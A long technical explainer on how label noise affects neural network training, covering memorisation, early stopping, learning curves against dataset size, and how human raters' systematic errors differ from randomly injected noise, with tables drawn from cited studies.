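A learning rate tuned on clean labels will make noise look more harmful than it is, because noisier labels need a lower rate. A reasonable approach is to try three to five rates on each copy of the dataset and keep the one that performs best on the validation set. If the copies differ in size, their epochs contain different numbers of steps, so the curves should be plotted against training steps.

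One random seed should control which labels are wrong, and another should control the network's starting weights and the order of the data. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a difference between runs came from the label errors or from the training setup. Baygorrea and Gomes trained ten networks at each noise rate, then did nine extra runs, one for each combination of three sets of errors and three starting points. At 40% noise, the standard deviation between runs was 0.2 percentage points at the best epoch and 1.1 at the end of training, so comparisons late in training need more repeats.

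The size of the test set also limits how small a difference the experiment can detect. With 1,000 items, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about one percentage point. The gap between two models tested on separate sets of that size would have to be nearly three points to be clear, though a smaller gap can be enough if both are tested on the same items.

It also helps to track the mislabelled training items separately, recording how often the model predicts their true class and how often it predicts their wrong training label. If real raters mislabel 18% of items, a re-checked sample of 500 will contain about 90 mislabelled ones, enough to see the model go from reproducing almost none of the wrong labels to reproducing nearly all of them.

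A network can reproduce a wrong label without having memorised it. In one test, Baygorrea and Gomes changed 40% of each digit's labels to the next digit up. After one epoch the network matched 21% of the wrong labels, but it was making the same mistake on correctly labelled digits, and this accounted for 19 of the 21 percentage points.

### The usual course of training: ten classes at 40% noise

A neural network usually learns the common pattern first and memorises the wrong labels later. Early in training, the correct labels cause most of the change in the network's weights (its adjustable numbers), because the effects of random errors largely cancel out. Once the network gets the correctly labelled items right, they cause much smaller adjustments than the mislabelled items, which a big network has enough spare capacity to fit one by one.

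Suppose 40% of the labels in a ten-class training set are wrong at random. If a network has learned the pattern perfectly and memorised nothing, its training-set accuracy is 100% against the true labels and 60% against the given ones. Once it has memorised every given label, its accuracy is 60% against the true labels and 100% against the given ones.

Memorisation also lowers accuracy on new items. A model that labels each new item by copying the given label of the most similar training item would score 60%, even if that training item always belonged to the same class as the new item, because only 60% of the given labels are correct.

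Baygorrea and Gomes's networks followed this course closely at 40% noise. The networks' in-sample accuracy against the true labels, shown below, is calculated from the paper's figures for correctly labelled and mislabelled items.

| | In-sample, given labels | In-sample, true labels | Out-of-sample, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal, before memorisation | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Measured around epoch 5 | 59% | about 97% | 96.5% |
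| Ideal, after memorisation | 100% | 60% | about 60% |
| Measured at epoch 200 | 98.7% | about 60% | 65.9% |

The final 65.9% is slightly better than pure copying would give, so the network was still averaging a little over neighbouring items. A vote among the three most similar training items would score about 73%.

The same pattern appeared at the other noise rates:

| Noise rate | Best test accuracy | Average epoch of the best | Test accuracy at epoch 200 | Expected from copying the nearest label |
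|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.6% | 109 | 98.5% | 100% |
| 20% | 97.3% | 6 | 85.5% | 80% |
| 40% | 96.5% | 5 | 65.9% | 60% |
| 60% | 94.8% | 4 | 43.0% | 40% |
| 80% | 86.3% | 3 | 20.0% | 20% |

The amount of label noise a model can tolerate therefore depends heavily on when training stops. A team that needs 90% accuracy could tolerate 60% noise here if it stopped after four epochs, but not even 20% if it trained for 200. A published accuracy for noisy labels is hard to interpret without knowing the epoch at which it was measured. For example, Cordeiro and Carneiro's survey lists 79.4% for ordinary training on CIFAR-10 at 50% noise, but doesn't state whether this is from the best epoch or the last.

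### How researchers discovered memorisation

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed how easily networks memorise. They replaced all of CIFAR-10's training labels with random ones and trained a standard image network on them. It reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and 9.8% on the test set, about what guessing would give. Trained on the true labels with the same settings, it scored 85.8% on the test set. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels spread over 1,000 classes.

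High training accuracy on the given labels is therefore no evidence that a model has learned anything useful. Slow training isn't a reliable warning either, because training on random labels took only a small multiple of the usual time. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and test error rose steadily as the share of random labels increased.

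These experiments looked mainly at the end of training. Baygorrea and Gomes credit Arpit and colleagues (2017), among others, with describing how networks learn consistent patterns before they fit the wrong labels. There is also a theoretical reason to expect this order. According to *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), Li and colleagues showed in 2020 that a network's weights must move far from their starting values before it can overfit wrong labels. If training stops early, the weights haven't moved that far.

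### Early stopping

Early stopping means ending training when out-of-sample accuracy is highest, or going back to a copy of the model saved at that point. In the MNIST runs above, perfectly timed stopping would have added 31 percentage points of accuracy at 40% noise and 66 points at 80%, but almost nothing on clean labels. Zhang and colleagues also found that early stopping didn't necessarily help on CIFAR-10 with its original labels.

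The surest way to find the stopping point is a validation set with trusted labels. A few hundred items are enough to detect a 30-point fall. If there are no trusted labels, held-out labels from the same raters can work when the errors are uniform and random. With K classes, noise rate e and true accuracy A, the measured accuracy is

A(1 − e) + (1 − A)e/(K − 1)

With ten classes and 40% noise in the validation labels, a fall in true accuracy from 96.5% to 65.9% would appear as a fall from about 58% to 41%. The peak is in the same place but is harder to see, so the validation set has to be larger.

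In-sample accuracy against the given labels can also reveal memorisation, provided that the noise rate is known. A model can exceed 1 − e only by reproducing wrong labels. If its accuracy against the given labels is a, the share of wrong labels that it reproduces is at least

(a − (1 − e))/e

At 40% noise, an in-sample accuracy of 70% means that the model is reproducing at least a quarter of the wrong labels. This check can help diagnose a finished run, but it comes too late to find the best stopping point. Baygorrea and Gomes's networks reached their best test accuracy at about epoch 5 at this noise level, but didn't reproduce a tenth of the wrong labels until epoch 12.

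Waiting for the training loss (the measure of error that training reduces) to level off is worse. Baygorrea and Gomes tested a rule that stopped training once the loss had fallen by less than 1% over five epochs. Both this rule and training to the end gave accuracy 12 to 66 percentage points below that of the best epoch. They also tried stopping when a measure of how the network spread its probabilities over the classes peaked. This did about as well as established rules up to 40% noise, but much worse at 60% and above.

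### Signs of memorisation before accuracy falls

*Fisher Rank Inflation* (Bathula and Joshi, 2026) looks for signs of memorisation in the adjustments that training makes to the weights in a network's last layer. Each training item contributes its own adjustment. While the network is learning a shared pattern, these adjustments vary in only a few directions. Wrong labels add adjustments in many other directions.

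They measured this variety with a quantity called effective rank. If pₖ is the share of the variation that lies along direction k, the effective rank is

exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

This measure equals 1 when all the variation lies along one direction, and 50 when it is spread evenly over 50 directions. In the experiments, the measure rose as the network began to memorise wrong labels and fell afterwards. For an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, the peak averaged 29 with clean labels, 63 at 20% noise, 79 at 40% and 97 at 60%.

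The same thing happened with human labelling errors. Bathula and Joshi trained on the version of Wei and colleagues' relabelled CIFAR-10 in which about 40% of the labels are wrong. Over five runs, the rank began to rise an average of 29 epochs before test accuracy visibly fell, with a standard deviation of 13 epochs.

This can't yet serve as a warning during training, because Bathula and Joshi dated the start of the rise to the epoch at which the rank had completed 20% of its total increase, and that total is known only after the run ends. They present the lead time as a comparison made in hindsight, not as a stopping rule. For vision transformers, a different kind of image network, the lead also depended more on the thresholds they chose.

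The method may be more useful for finding wrong labels. On the human-labelled data, 94 of the 100 items that contributed most to the rank were mislabelled, compared with 40% of all the items examined. It was much less reliable further down the ranking. Given a random pair of one mislabelled and one correctly labelled item, it scored the mislabelled one higher only 61% of the time. A team could therefore use it to pick a short list for experts to re-check, but not to delete every error automatically.

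Cordeiro and Carneiro describe a simpler method, which treats an item's label as probably correct if the item has a small loss early in training. Its main weakness is that difficult items with correct labels also have a large loss. Bathula and Joshi tested whether effective rank had the same problem, and found that difficult but correctly labelled items contributed almost nothing to the rank.

### Exceptions to the usual course

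Networks sometimes begin fitting wrong labels before correct ones. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained small networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. They used full-batch training, in which every adjustment takes the whole training set into account. The networks began fitting the wrong labels slightly earlier, as did a three-layer network trained the same way on MNIST. Liu and Lu's explanation is that a wrong label can produce a larger adjustment than a correct one early in training. Most large training runs use small batches, so this result is mainly a reason not to assume that the earliest epochs are safe with every training method.

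Their work also shows that a network can learn a rule and still have poor test accuracy. With 80% of the training labels wrong, the networks answered poorly. But when Liu and Lu kept only the strongest repeating wave in each unit's weights, accuracy on new sums was almost perfect. The networks had learned the rule, but the errors they had also memorised lowered their accuracy. This repair relied on knowing what the solution to modular addition looks like, so it isn't available for most tasks.

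Epoch-wise double descent is another exception, in which test error falls, rises during memorisation and then falls again as training continues. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* cites a theoretical model by Stephenson and Lee (2021) in which moderate label noise can lead to lower error late in training for smaller models. Liu and Lu found double descent over model size instead. Test error was highest for networks just large enough to fit all the training labels, and fell again as the networks grew.

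A second improvement is possible, but planning a run around it would be risky. After 200 epochs at 40% noise, Baygorrea and Gomes's networks were still 31 points below their early peak. A team that wants to keep training can save the model from the first peak and replace it only if a later model does better on trusted labels.

### Does moderate noise help?

Some researchers report that a moderate amount of label noise improves learning. Hpone Myint, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Scalable Meta-Learning of near-optimal Interpretable Models via Synthetic Model Generations*, make this claim about a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Theirs reads a table of labelled examples and produces a decision tree, a set of yes-or-no questions that classifies similar examples. They trained it at five noise levels:

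| Noise level | Approximate peak accuracy | Course of training |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 20% and 30% | 0.68 | Peak within 25,000 steps |
| 40% | 0.66 | Peak after about 40,000 steps |
| 50% | 0.56 | No lasting improvement in 100,000 steps |

The evidence for a benefit is weak. The comparison has no run without noise, and accuracy peaks at about the same level with 10%, 20% and 30% noise. The closest low-noise baseline is a separate experiment on data with the study's standard 5% noise, where accuracy peaked at about 0.675. A gain of half a percentage point is smaller than the standard errors of 0.6 to 0.7 points in the paper's main benchmark, and the noise curves have no error bars.

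The noise was also in an unusual place. The researchers added errors to the labels in the tables that the transformer read, but the decision tree it had to produce still came from the clean labels. The transformer was learning to find the right answer from messy input, which is useful practice for real data. A rater's mistake instead changes the answer a model learns to give, so even a clear benefit here wouldn't show that such mistakes help.

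Noise that changes during training has better theoretical support. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (2025) analyses a method that flips a new random selection of labels at each step. In its model, the flips eventually stop memorisation from growing while the useful pattern continues to strengthen. Raters' errors, however, are the same in every epoch, so a network can memorise them.

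### Curves against the number of labels

To decide whether more labels would help, one has to vary the size of the training set as well as the noise rate.

Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, ran a graded-noise experiment on a dataset of 8,124 mushrooms in two classes. They trained decision trees on up to about 300 examples at noise rates from 0% to 50%, tested them on correctly labelled mushrooms and averaged ten repeats. With clean labels, accuracy eventually reached 100%. At 50% noise, where two-class labels carry no information, adding examples did not help. At the noise rates in between, accuracy improved with more examples, and cleaner labels gave better accuracy for the same number of examples.

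The noise factor from the previous section suggests how far apart such curves should be. It makes 280 noisy labels equivalent to about 179 clean ones at 10% noise, 101 at 20%, 45 at 30% and 11 at 40%. A curve at 40% noise may therefore look almost flat over this range even though the labels are still informative.

In *Investigating classification learning curves for automatically generated and labelled plant images*, Beck, Bidinosti and colleagues (2022) found that label noise can do more damage than increasing the training data needed for every accuracy target by the same proportion. They trained a 50-layer network to recognise nine plant species, using nested subsets of 90,000 images. When they changed 5% of the labels, they kept each wrong label the same in every subset that contained the image. They trained five networks for each subset and tested them on 900 correctly labelled images.

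Over much of the range, test error followed a power law, error = c × Nᵅ, where N is the number of training images and c and α are constants. The exponent α was about −0.62 with clean labels and about −0.38 with 5% noise. Doubling the data therefore cut the error by 35% with clean labels but only 23% with noisy ones. Halving the error took about three times as much data with clean labels and six times as much with noisy ones.

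For two classes, the noise factor at 5% noise is only 1.23, and it would lower the curve without changing its slope. One possible explanation for the difference is memorisation. A network that copied nearby labels would have an error rate of at least 5% however much data it had, and a straight line fitted on logarithmic axes is shallower when the curve is levelling off towards such a floor. Another possible explanation is that Beck and colleagues chose their stopping points using validation images with the same 5% noise. They didn't test either explanation, so the size of the change may be specific to their setup, but a small pilot can clearly underestimate the effect of noise at full scale.

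### Telling slower learning from no learning

A flat curve may mean that the labels contain no usable information, or that the model is learning too slowly for the experiment to detect. The control with random labels helps distinguish the two. Suppose a two-class model scores 52% and the control scores 50%. On 1,000 test items, the standard error is 1.6 points, so the difference could easily be chance. On 10,000 items, the standard error is 0.5 points, and the same difference would be strong evidence of learning.

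If the model does beat the control, the next step is to train it on about four times as many labels. At 40% noise, even this may give only a modest gain because of the 25-fold noise factor, so the curve should be compared with the improvement the factor predicts, not with the clean curve.

If the model doesn't beat the control, the team can narrow down the cause by measuring the model's accuracy on the training set against the given labels. If that accuracy climbs towards 100%, the network is memorising, and more training steps are unlikely to help. If it stays flat, the problem may be the training settings, which the team can check by training on a small set of clean labels and trying lower learning rates. The transformer at 50% noise made no progress in four times as many steps as the low-noise runs needed to peak, which suggests that it wasn't just learning slowly.

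| Shape of the curves | Likely diagnosis | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| In-sample accuracy against given labels levels off near 1 − e; out-of-sample accuracy is high and steady | The model has learned the pattern and memorised little | Stop training |
| In-sample accuracy against given labels passes 1 − e; out-of-sample accuracy falls | Memorisation | Go back to the best saved model |
| In-sample accuracy against given labels nears 100%; out-of-sample accuracy never beats the random-label control | The labels carry no usable information, or there are too few of them | Re-check a sample, then try about four times as many labels |
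| Every accuracy stays near the level of guessing | Poor training settings, an unsuitable model or uninformative labels | Try clean labels and lower learning rates |
| Out-of-sample accuracy is low but still rising at the end | Slower learning | Train for longer |
| Out-of-sample accuracy is clearly below guessing | Noise beyond the information limit | Re-check labels class by class |
| Out-of-sample accuracy falls, then recovers | Possible epoch-wise double descent | Keep the model from the first peak until a later one beats it |
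| Against the number of labels, error is higher than with clean labels but falls at the same rate | Noise multiplies the number of labels needed by a constant factor | Compare the price of more labels with that of cleaner ones |
| Against the number of labels, error falls more slowly than with clean labels | The cost of noise grows with scale, perhaps through memorisation | Stop earlier, or correct labels before buying more |
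| Accuracy on new items is high against the raters' labels but low against trusted labels | The model has learned the raters' systematic errors | Get labels from a different source |

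## How less expert raters' mistakes differ from injected noise

Suppose two teams each train a model to sort film reviews into positive and negative, and 20% of each team's training labels are wrong. One team's raters make their mistakes at random. The other team's raters mislabel only sarcastic praise, which makes up a fifth of their reviews and which they always label positive.

With enough data, the model trained on labels with random errors approaches 100% true accuracy, but it matches only 80% of the same raters' labels on new reviews. The model trained on labels from raters who misread sarcasm learns to call sarcastic reviews positive. Its true accuracy stays at 80% no matter how much data it gets, even though it matches 100% of its raters' labels.

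The worse model therefore has the better-looking learning curve. Other checks that rely only on the raters' labels fail too. Raters who all misread sarcasm agree on every review, so the agreement formula gives an error rate of zero. Raters who make independent random errors 20% of the time agree on only 68% of reviews, so they look much less reliable.

Reidsma and Carletta argued in *Reliability Measurement Without Limits* (2008) that a model trained on language data can cope with a lot of disagreement between raters if the disagreement looks like random noise, but that it learns patterned mistakes along with the real patterns, which makes its measured performance look better than it is.

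A short formula gives the size of the distortion. On correctly labelled test items, accuracy against the raters' labels and true accuracy are the same. They differ only on the mislabelled items, so

accuracy against the raters' labels − true accuracy = e(w − t)

where e is the noise rate of the test labels, w is the share of mislabelled items on which the model repeats the raters' wrong label, and t is the share on which it gives the true label. For random errors in the example, w is 0 and t is 1, so measured accuracy is 20 points too low. For the misread sarcasm, w is 1 and t is 0, so it is 20 points too high.

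### How real mistakes depart from random flips

Raters make more mistakes on hard items. *NoisywikiHow* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2023) cites several studies from 2008 and 2009 for this. It also cites Beigman and Beigman Klebanov's *Learning with Annotation Noise* (2009) for the point that raters differ in their preferences and biases.

Clustering errors can change what a model learns even if the overall noise rate stays the same. The table shows four ways to spread 20% noise over a two-class dataset, given unlimited data and a model that learns the most common label for each kind of item.

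| Where the errors fall | True accuracy | Accuracy against the raters' labels |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of labels wrong on every kind of item | 100% | 80% |
| 45% wrong on two-fifths of the items, about 3% on the rest | 100% | 80% |
| 60% wrong on a quarter of the items, about 7% on the rest | 75% | 85% |
| 100% wrong on a fifth of the items, none on the rest | 80% | 100% |

With 45% noise on the hard items, the model eventually learns to label them correctly, but it needs about 100 times as many labels for those items as it would without errors. With 60% noise on a quarter of the items, the model does worse than when raters are always wrong on a fifth, because once most labels on a kind of item are wrong, the model gets all such items wrong, including those the raters labelled correctly.

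Raters also tend to confuse similar classes. In the hundred-class version of Wei and colleagues' relabelled photographs, workers mislabelled about 20% of snakes and worms as each other, and most classes had fewer than four common wrong labels. Workers also overused some labels. They chose "man" more than 750 times and "streetcar" only about 200 times, although the collection has 500 training images of each. Confusion between similar classes does little harm by itself, as Rolnick and colleagues' test with skewed errors showed, but it lowers the information limit.

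Different raters often make the same mistake. In Wei and colleagues' ten-class data, three workers labelled each of the 50,000 images. If each worker had been equally likely to err on every image, and equally likely to pick any wrong class, all three would have given the same wrong label to about 3 images. The published percentages imply that they did so for about 240. Under the same assumptions, a majority vote would have cut the noise from 18% to about 6%, but the actual vote cut it only to 9%.

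Finally, some mistakes follow features that a model can detect. When a photograph showed a man holding a flatfish, the official label was usually "flatfish", but workers were more likely to choose "man". A network can easily learn to label any picture with a person in it "man". The workers were arguably not wrong, since both labels describe the picture, but a model that learns their rule will still score lower on the official test set.

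### Human and synthetic errors on the same photographs

To test whether these differences matter in training, Wei and colleagues made a synthetic version of each set of human labels. They measured how often workers confused each pair of classes, then flipped the true labels at random with those frequencies. The two versions therefore had the same noise rate and class confusions, but differed in which images had the wrong labels.

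The researchers trained the same 34-layer network on both versions. The table gives its accuracy on test images with their original labels. The figures for synthetic errors are calculated from the gaps the paper reports.

| Training labels | Noise rate | Test accuracy, human errors | Test accuracy, synthetic errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten classes, original labels | 0% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| Ten classes, majority vote of three workers | 9% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
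| Ten classes, one worker per image | 17% | 85.0% | 91.0% |
| Ten classes, a wrong label wherever any worker gave one | 40% | 77.7% | 86.7% |
| A hundred classes, original labels | 0% | 76.7% | 76.7% |
| A hundred classes, one worker per image | 40% | 55.5% | 56.7% |

With ten classes, a single worker's labels, 17% of which were wrong, lowered accuracy about as much as synthetic errors at a 40% rate. A team that tested its training method only on injected noise would have badly overestimated how much human error the method could tolerate.

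The set with 40% human error pools the mistakes of three workers. It is a useful stress test, but it doesn't show what mistakes a single worker with a 40% error rate would make.

With a hundred classes, the difference between human and synthetic errors almost disappeared, and human errors were slightly less harmful for five of the eleven training methods. This may be because a table of how often each of a hundred narrow classes is mistaken for another already captures much of what makes an image hard to label. With ten classes, "cat" covers both clear photographs and blurred ones that look like dogs, and random flips mislabel both equally often.

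Wei and colleagues also tracked memorisation on the ten-class data. They counted an item as memorised once the network gave any class a probability above 95%, and recorded separately whether that class was right. Networks became confidently wrong more readily with human errors than with synthetic ones at the same noise rate. The researchers attribute this to people mislabelling the more misleading images, which leaves the network with less evidence against the wrong label. A network can be confidently wrong because it memorised individual labels or because it learned a systematic error, and this measure doesn't distinguish between the two.

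Most of the damage was avoidable, however. DivideMix trains two networks, and each picks out labels that look wrong so that the other can treat those images as unlabelled. With 40% human error, it reached 92.6% accuracy, compared with 77.7% for ordinary training, and its result with synthetic errors was only 0.3 points higher. If most of the mistakes had been systematic, the method would have had little to detect. Human errors did more harm than random flips, but the images and the remaining labels still contained enough information to overcome most of them.

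### When the crowd outvotes the experts

A more direct test compares expert and non-expert labels on the same items. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, used 1,827 tweets in which each word is labelled as a noun, verb or other part of speech. Seventeen trained annotators had produced the original labels. Other researchers later collected labels from crowd workers and combined them by majority vote. The majority label differed from the experts' label for 20.46% of the words.

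Chong and colleagues tested eight levels of label noise, from 0% to 20%. They produced the noise in several ways, including uniform flips, flips that followed the pattern of confusions between classes, and the crowd's actual mistakes. At each level they trained a language model and scored it against both the noisy labels and the experts' labels.

As the noise rate rose, true accuracy stayed high with either type of random flip, while accuracy against the noisy labels fell. With human mistakes, true accuracy fell roughly in a straight line, and for the more realistic types, accuracy against the noisy labels appeared to increase. This is the same pattern as in the film-review example, but with mistakes made by real people.

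A second experiment gives exact figures for two kinds of human error. One dataset had 5% noise, mostly from individual workers who disagreed with the experts. The other used the crowd's majority labels throughout. For each dataset, Chong and colleagues trained 40 versions of the model on noisy labels and chose one using noisy validation labels.

| Training labels | Noise rate | Accuracy against noisy labels | True accuracy |
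|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly individual workers' mistakes | 5% | 89.3% | 92.8% |
| The crowd's majority labels | 20.46% | 89.3% | 82.0% |

Judged only by their noisy scores, these models look equally good, but their true accuracies are almost 11 points apart. The formula at the start of this section shows why. At 5% noise, the model must have given the true label for at least 70% of the mislabelled words and repeated the raters' mistake on at most 15%. With the crowd's majority labels, it repeated between 48% and 68% of the mistakes, assuming that the test tweets have the same noise rate as the whole collection. It had not trained on these words, so it can't have memorised their labels.

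Using expert validation labels to choose among the 40 versions trained on the crowd's majority labels raised true accuracy only from 82.0% to 82.1%. Expert labels can reveal mistakes that every version has learned, but choosing a different version won't remove them.

The crowd's shared mistakes were also harder to find automatically. Chong and colleagues ranked test items by the model's loss, which tends to be large for wrong labels, and checked as many of the top items as there were errors in the data. This found 66% of the errors in the dataset with 5% noise, but only 48% of those in the crowd's labels. Once a model has learned a mistake, its loss on that label is small, so ranking by loss can miss it.

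The experiment has some weaknesses. It treats the experts' labels as free of errors, and because the crowd's labels have four times the noise rate of the other dataset, the table alone can't separate the effect of the amount of error from the effect of its kind. The graded experiment is better evidence on that point because it compares different kinds of error at the same rates. Part-of-speech labels also depend on conventions that trained annotators have studied and crowd workers may not know, so some of the 20% may be a consistent use of different conventions. That would make the labels easier to learn, which fits the results, but it would also mean that the 20% overstates the crowd's ignorance of grammar.

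### Two experiments where realistic errors looked milder

Wu and colleagues concluded the opposite, that a model generalises better with realistic errors than with synthetic ones. Their dataset contains 89,143 short instructions from a how-to website, such as "Check calories on food packaging", and the task is to choose which of 158 goals each one serves.

Wu and colleagues simulated the realistic errors without raters. They kept a label and replaced the instruction above it with a similar one from another category, starting with the instructions that had the closest match, since a person would be most likely to confuse those. For example, "Rinse off the paste using warm water" appears under the goal of colouring hair, though it comes from an article on lightening skin. For comparison, they made a second set of errors by flipping labels uniformly at random.

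Their conclusion rests on accuracy over 20 epochs, which stayed much flatter with the realistic errors when the noise rate was high. But the best accuracy that the model reached at any point in training gives a different picture:

| Noise rate | Best accuracy, similar instructions swapped in | Best accuracy, random flips |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60.3% | 59.8% |
| 20% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| 40% | 54.6% | 55.7% |
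| 60% | 49.8% | 51.5% |

At 40% and 60% noise, the model peaked one to two points lower with realistic errors than with random ones, but it lost less when training continued. This may be because fitting a nearly right label requires only a small change to what the model has learned, while fitting a random label requires a larger and more disruptive one. Which kind of error is worse therefore depends on whether the team stops training early.

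The simulation may also be milder than real rater error. The replacement instructions could come from categories outside the 158 goals, and the test set contains nothing from those categories. An instruction from one of them under the heading "Coloring Hair" does less direct harm than a hair-colouring instruction under the wrong heading, because it doesn't teach the model a wrong answer for anything in the test.

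Accuracy also depends on which categories contain the errors. In a separate comparison, Wu and colleagues kept the noise at 10% of the training set but put all of it in one group of categories at a time. Accuracy was 60.1% when the errors were in closely related categories and 58.0% when they were in rare ones. That 10% is about 7,300 items, and the rare categories contain only about 13,300, so more than half of their labels would have been wrong.

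The other experiment is in *Clean or Annotate* (Chen, Yu and Bowman, 2021), a study of how to spend a labelling budget. It uses a dataset of sentences that several people had labelled as positive, negative, neutral or mixed. To imitate cheap labelling, the researchers drew one person's answer at random for each of 12,000 sentences. For the synthetic version, they changed 20% of the agreed labels. Within each class, half of the changed labels became one particular wrong label, and the rest were split between the other two.

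Training on agreed labels gave 57.3% accuracy in the natural setting, and training on single people's answers gave 57.2%. In the synthetic setting, the agreed labels gave 57.9% and the altered labels 56.6%. Accuracy was therefore 0.1 points lower with human error and 1.3 points lower with synthetic error, but Chen and colleagues don't state the natural noise rate, so this isn't a comparison at equal rates. Results on this task also varied between random seeds with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, and each figure averages only three seeds.

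Chen and colleagues asked whether synthetic noise makes methods that try to correct for errors look more effective than they are. Eight methods performed about equally well on synthetic noise, with a standard deviation between them of 0.28 points, compared with 0.34 on natural noise. That difference is too small to be strong evidence, and the range from best to worst was 0.9 points in both settings. Wu and colleagues provide stronger evidence that synthetic noise overstates the benefit. At 60% noise, a method that treats items with a small loss as correctly labelled improved accuracy by 1.5 points with random flips, but lowered it by half a point with their realistic errors.

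### Why the comparisons disagree

These studies differ most in what they treat as the correct label. Chong and colleagues scored the crowd against trained experts, so an error still counted even when most workers made it. In the sentiment dataset, the agreed label came from the same pool of people whose individual answers served as the noisy labels. If most of them misread a sarcastic sentence, their reading became the correct label, and only the minority who understood it were counted as wrong. This design therefore misses most shared systematic errors, the kind that more data can't fix.

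The mix of errors also depends on how many people rate each item. One person's labels contain that person's lapses as well as any mistakes that everyone makes. A majority vote removes most of the lapses but keeps the shared mistakes. The noise rate is therefore lower, but a larger share of the remaining errors is systematic, and systematic errors do the most damage per label.

The result also depends on the kind of synthetic noise used. Wei and colleagues matched their synthetic noise to the class confusions of their human raters, so their ten-class result is particularly strong evidence that it matters which items people get wrong. Wu and colleagues used uniform flips, which differ from realistic errors in both the items affected and the classes confused, so their comparison can't separate the two effects.

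Together, the studies don't support a fixed conversion between human error and injected noise, such as counting each human error as two random ones. Human error is likely to do less harm than injected noise when it consists of near misses on ambiguous items that make up little of the test. It is likely to do more harm when most raters make the same errors and a model can predict them. These shared, predictable errors are the greater concern with less expert raters, because people who haven't learned a distinction tend to miss it every time.

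### A small improvement in the raters

Nanda, Gowal and Uesato (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels*, found that a small change in label quality can noticeably change training. They used almost two million online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. They treated these human labels as correct and used undertrained language models as the less expert raters.

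The researchers trained nine models, each on 220,000 comments, and stopped the training early so that the models would still make mistakes. They then averaged the models' outputs to label about 880,000 other comments, and these labels were 95% accurate. A further 46,000 comments kept their human labels.

The researchers then trained new models on the combined data using several methods. The simplest method ignored where each label came from. A better one started the same way, then trained further on the human labels alone. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one.

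With the 95% accurate labels, the extra training on human labels raised AUC by 0.6 points. The researchers then trained better raters on 880,000 comments, which raised label accuracy to 95.5%. With these labels, the extra training raised AUC by only 0.1 points, and the models now began to overfit during it. A third method, which gave the model separate outputs for human and synthetic labels, no longer outperformed the simplest method.

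A difference of half a percentage point could still explain this, because accuracy is a poor measure when few of the comments are toxic. The raters' own AUC rose from 96% to 97%, so they ranked a toxic comment below a harmless one a quarter less often. The researchers also roughly estimated that, in the original labels, the raters got about 40% of clearly toxic comments wrong but only 5% of clearly harmless ones. That would put Youden's J at about 0.55 despite the 95% accuracy.

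Nanda and colleagues call the sensitivity unexpected and advise caution in applying it elsewhere. They tested one type of model on one dataset, compared only two levels of label quality, and did not have time to try others. The better raters also trained with a larger batch size, so they may have differed from the worse ones in more than the amount of training data. Most importantly, the raters were models rather than people. The models that learned from them were built on the same kind of language model, and may have found the raters' mistakes easier to copy than a person's.

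The study also shows that a model's overall performance can improve while a systematic error remains. Every model tended to give higher toxicity scores to comments that mentioned certain groups, such as those defined by religion or sexuality. Given two harmless comments, only one of which mentioned such a group, the models scored that one as more toxic about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased model. Extra training on human labels raised AUC but barely changed this figure. Even the model trained only on human labels had nearly the same bias.

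### Building a better simulation of rater error

A graded-noise experiment is more informative if its errors resemble those of the raters who will do the work. The best source is real mistakes. Chong and colleagues describe three ways to get them from a dataset that has both ordinary and trusted labels:

- Replace trusted labels with dissenting ones, chosen at random from all the answers that disagreed. This imitates patchy quality control.
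- Pick a worker at random and apply all of that worker's dissenting labels, then add another worker, and so on until the data reaches the target noise rate. This preserves each person's habits, but requires a record of who gave which label.
- Use the majority vote of ordinary workers wherever it differs from the trusted label. This preserves the mistakes that most of them share.

An experimenter who lowers the noise rate in a simulation of systematic error has to keep the remaining errors systematic. Suppose raters who misread sarcasm mislabel 20% of reviews, and the experimenter wants 8% noise. The experimenter should choose a narrower kind of sarcasm that makes up 8% of the reviews, leave all of those labels wrong, and correct the rest. True accuracy would then level off at 92%. If the experimenter instead kept a random 40% of the wrong labels, 60% of the sarcastic reviews would have the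 right label, and a model with enough data would learn to classify them all correctly.

If no real mistakes are available, trained models can stand in for raters. Dawson and Polikar (2021), in *Rethinking Noisy Label Models*, trained ten separate networks on 200 handwritten digits each, then had each network label a different part of the remaining data. About 7.6% of the labels were wrong. Using several networks means that the simulated raters tend to make different mistakes. It also matters that the networks label only images they did not train on, because a network may have memorised the correct labels for its training images.

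However, the experimenter can't set the noise rate directly and has to adjust the amount of training until the rate is right. Models of the same type may also share too many mistakes. Nanda and colleagues originally wanted each of their nine models to vote, as human raters would, but the models' errors were so similar that voting made the labels unacceptably inaccurate. Mixing different types of model, or giving them different information about each item, should make the simulated raters less alike.

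### Checking the simulation against expert labels

Whatever the method, a small expert-labelled sample can show whether the simulated errors are realistic. Suppose experts label 500 randomly chosen items without seeing the raters' answers, and the raters turn out to be wrong on 18% of them. The team can then have the simulated raters label the same 500 items and make four comparisons:

1. Compare the noise rates class by class, along with the most common wrong labels.
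2. Compare how often two raters give the same wrong answer to the same item. If this happens much more often with the real raters, the simulation has too few shared mistakes.
3. Train one model on the real raters' labels and another on the simulated ones, leaving the 500 items out of both training sets. For each model, measure w, the share of its raters' mistakes that it repeats on those items.
4. Compare the two models' losses on the mislabelled items with their losses on the correctly labelled ones. The two groups should overlap by a similar amount in both cases.

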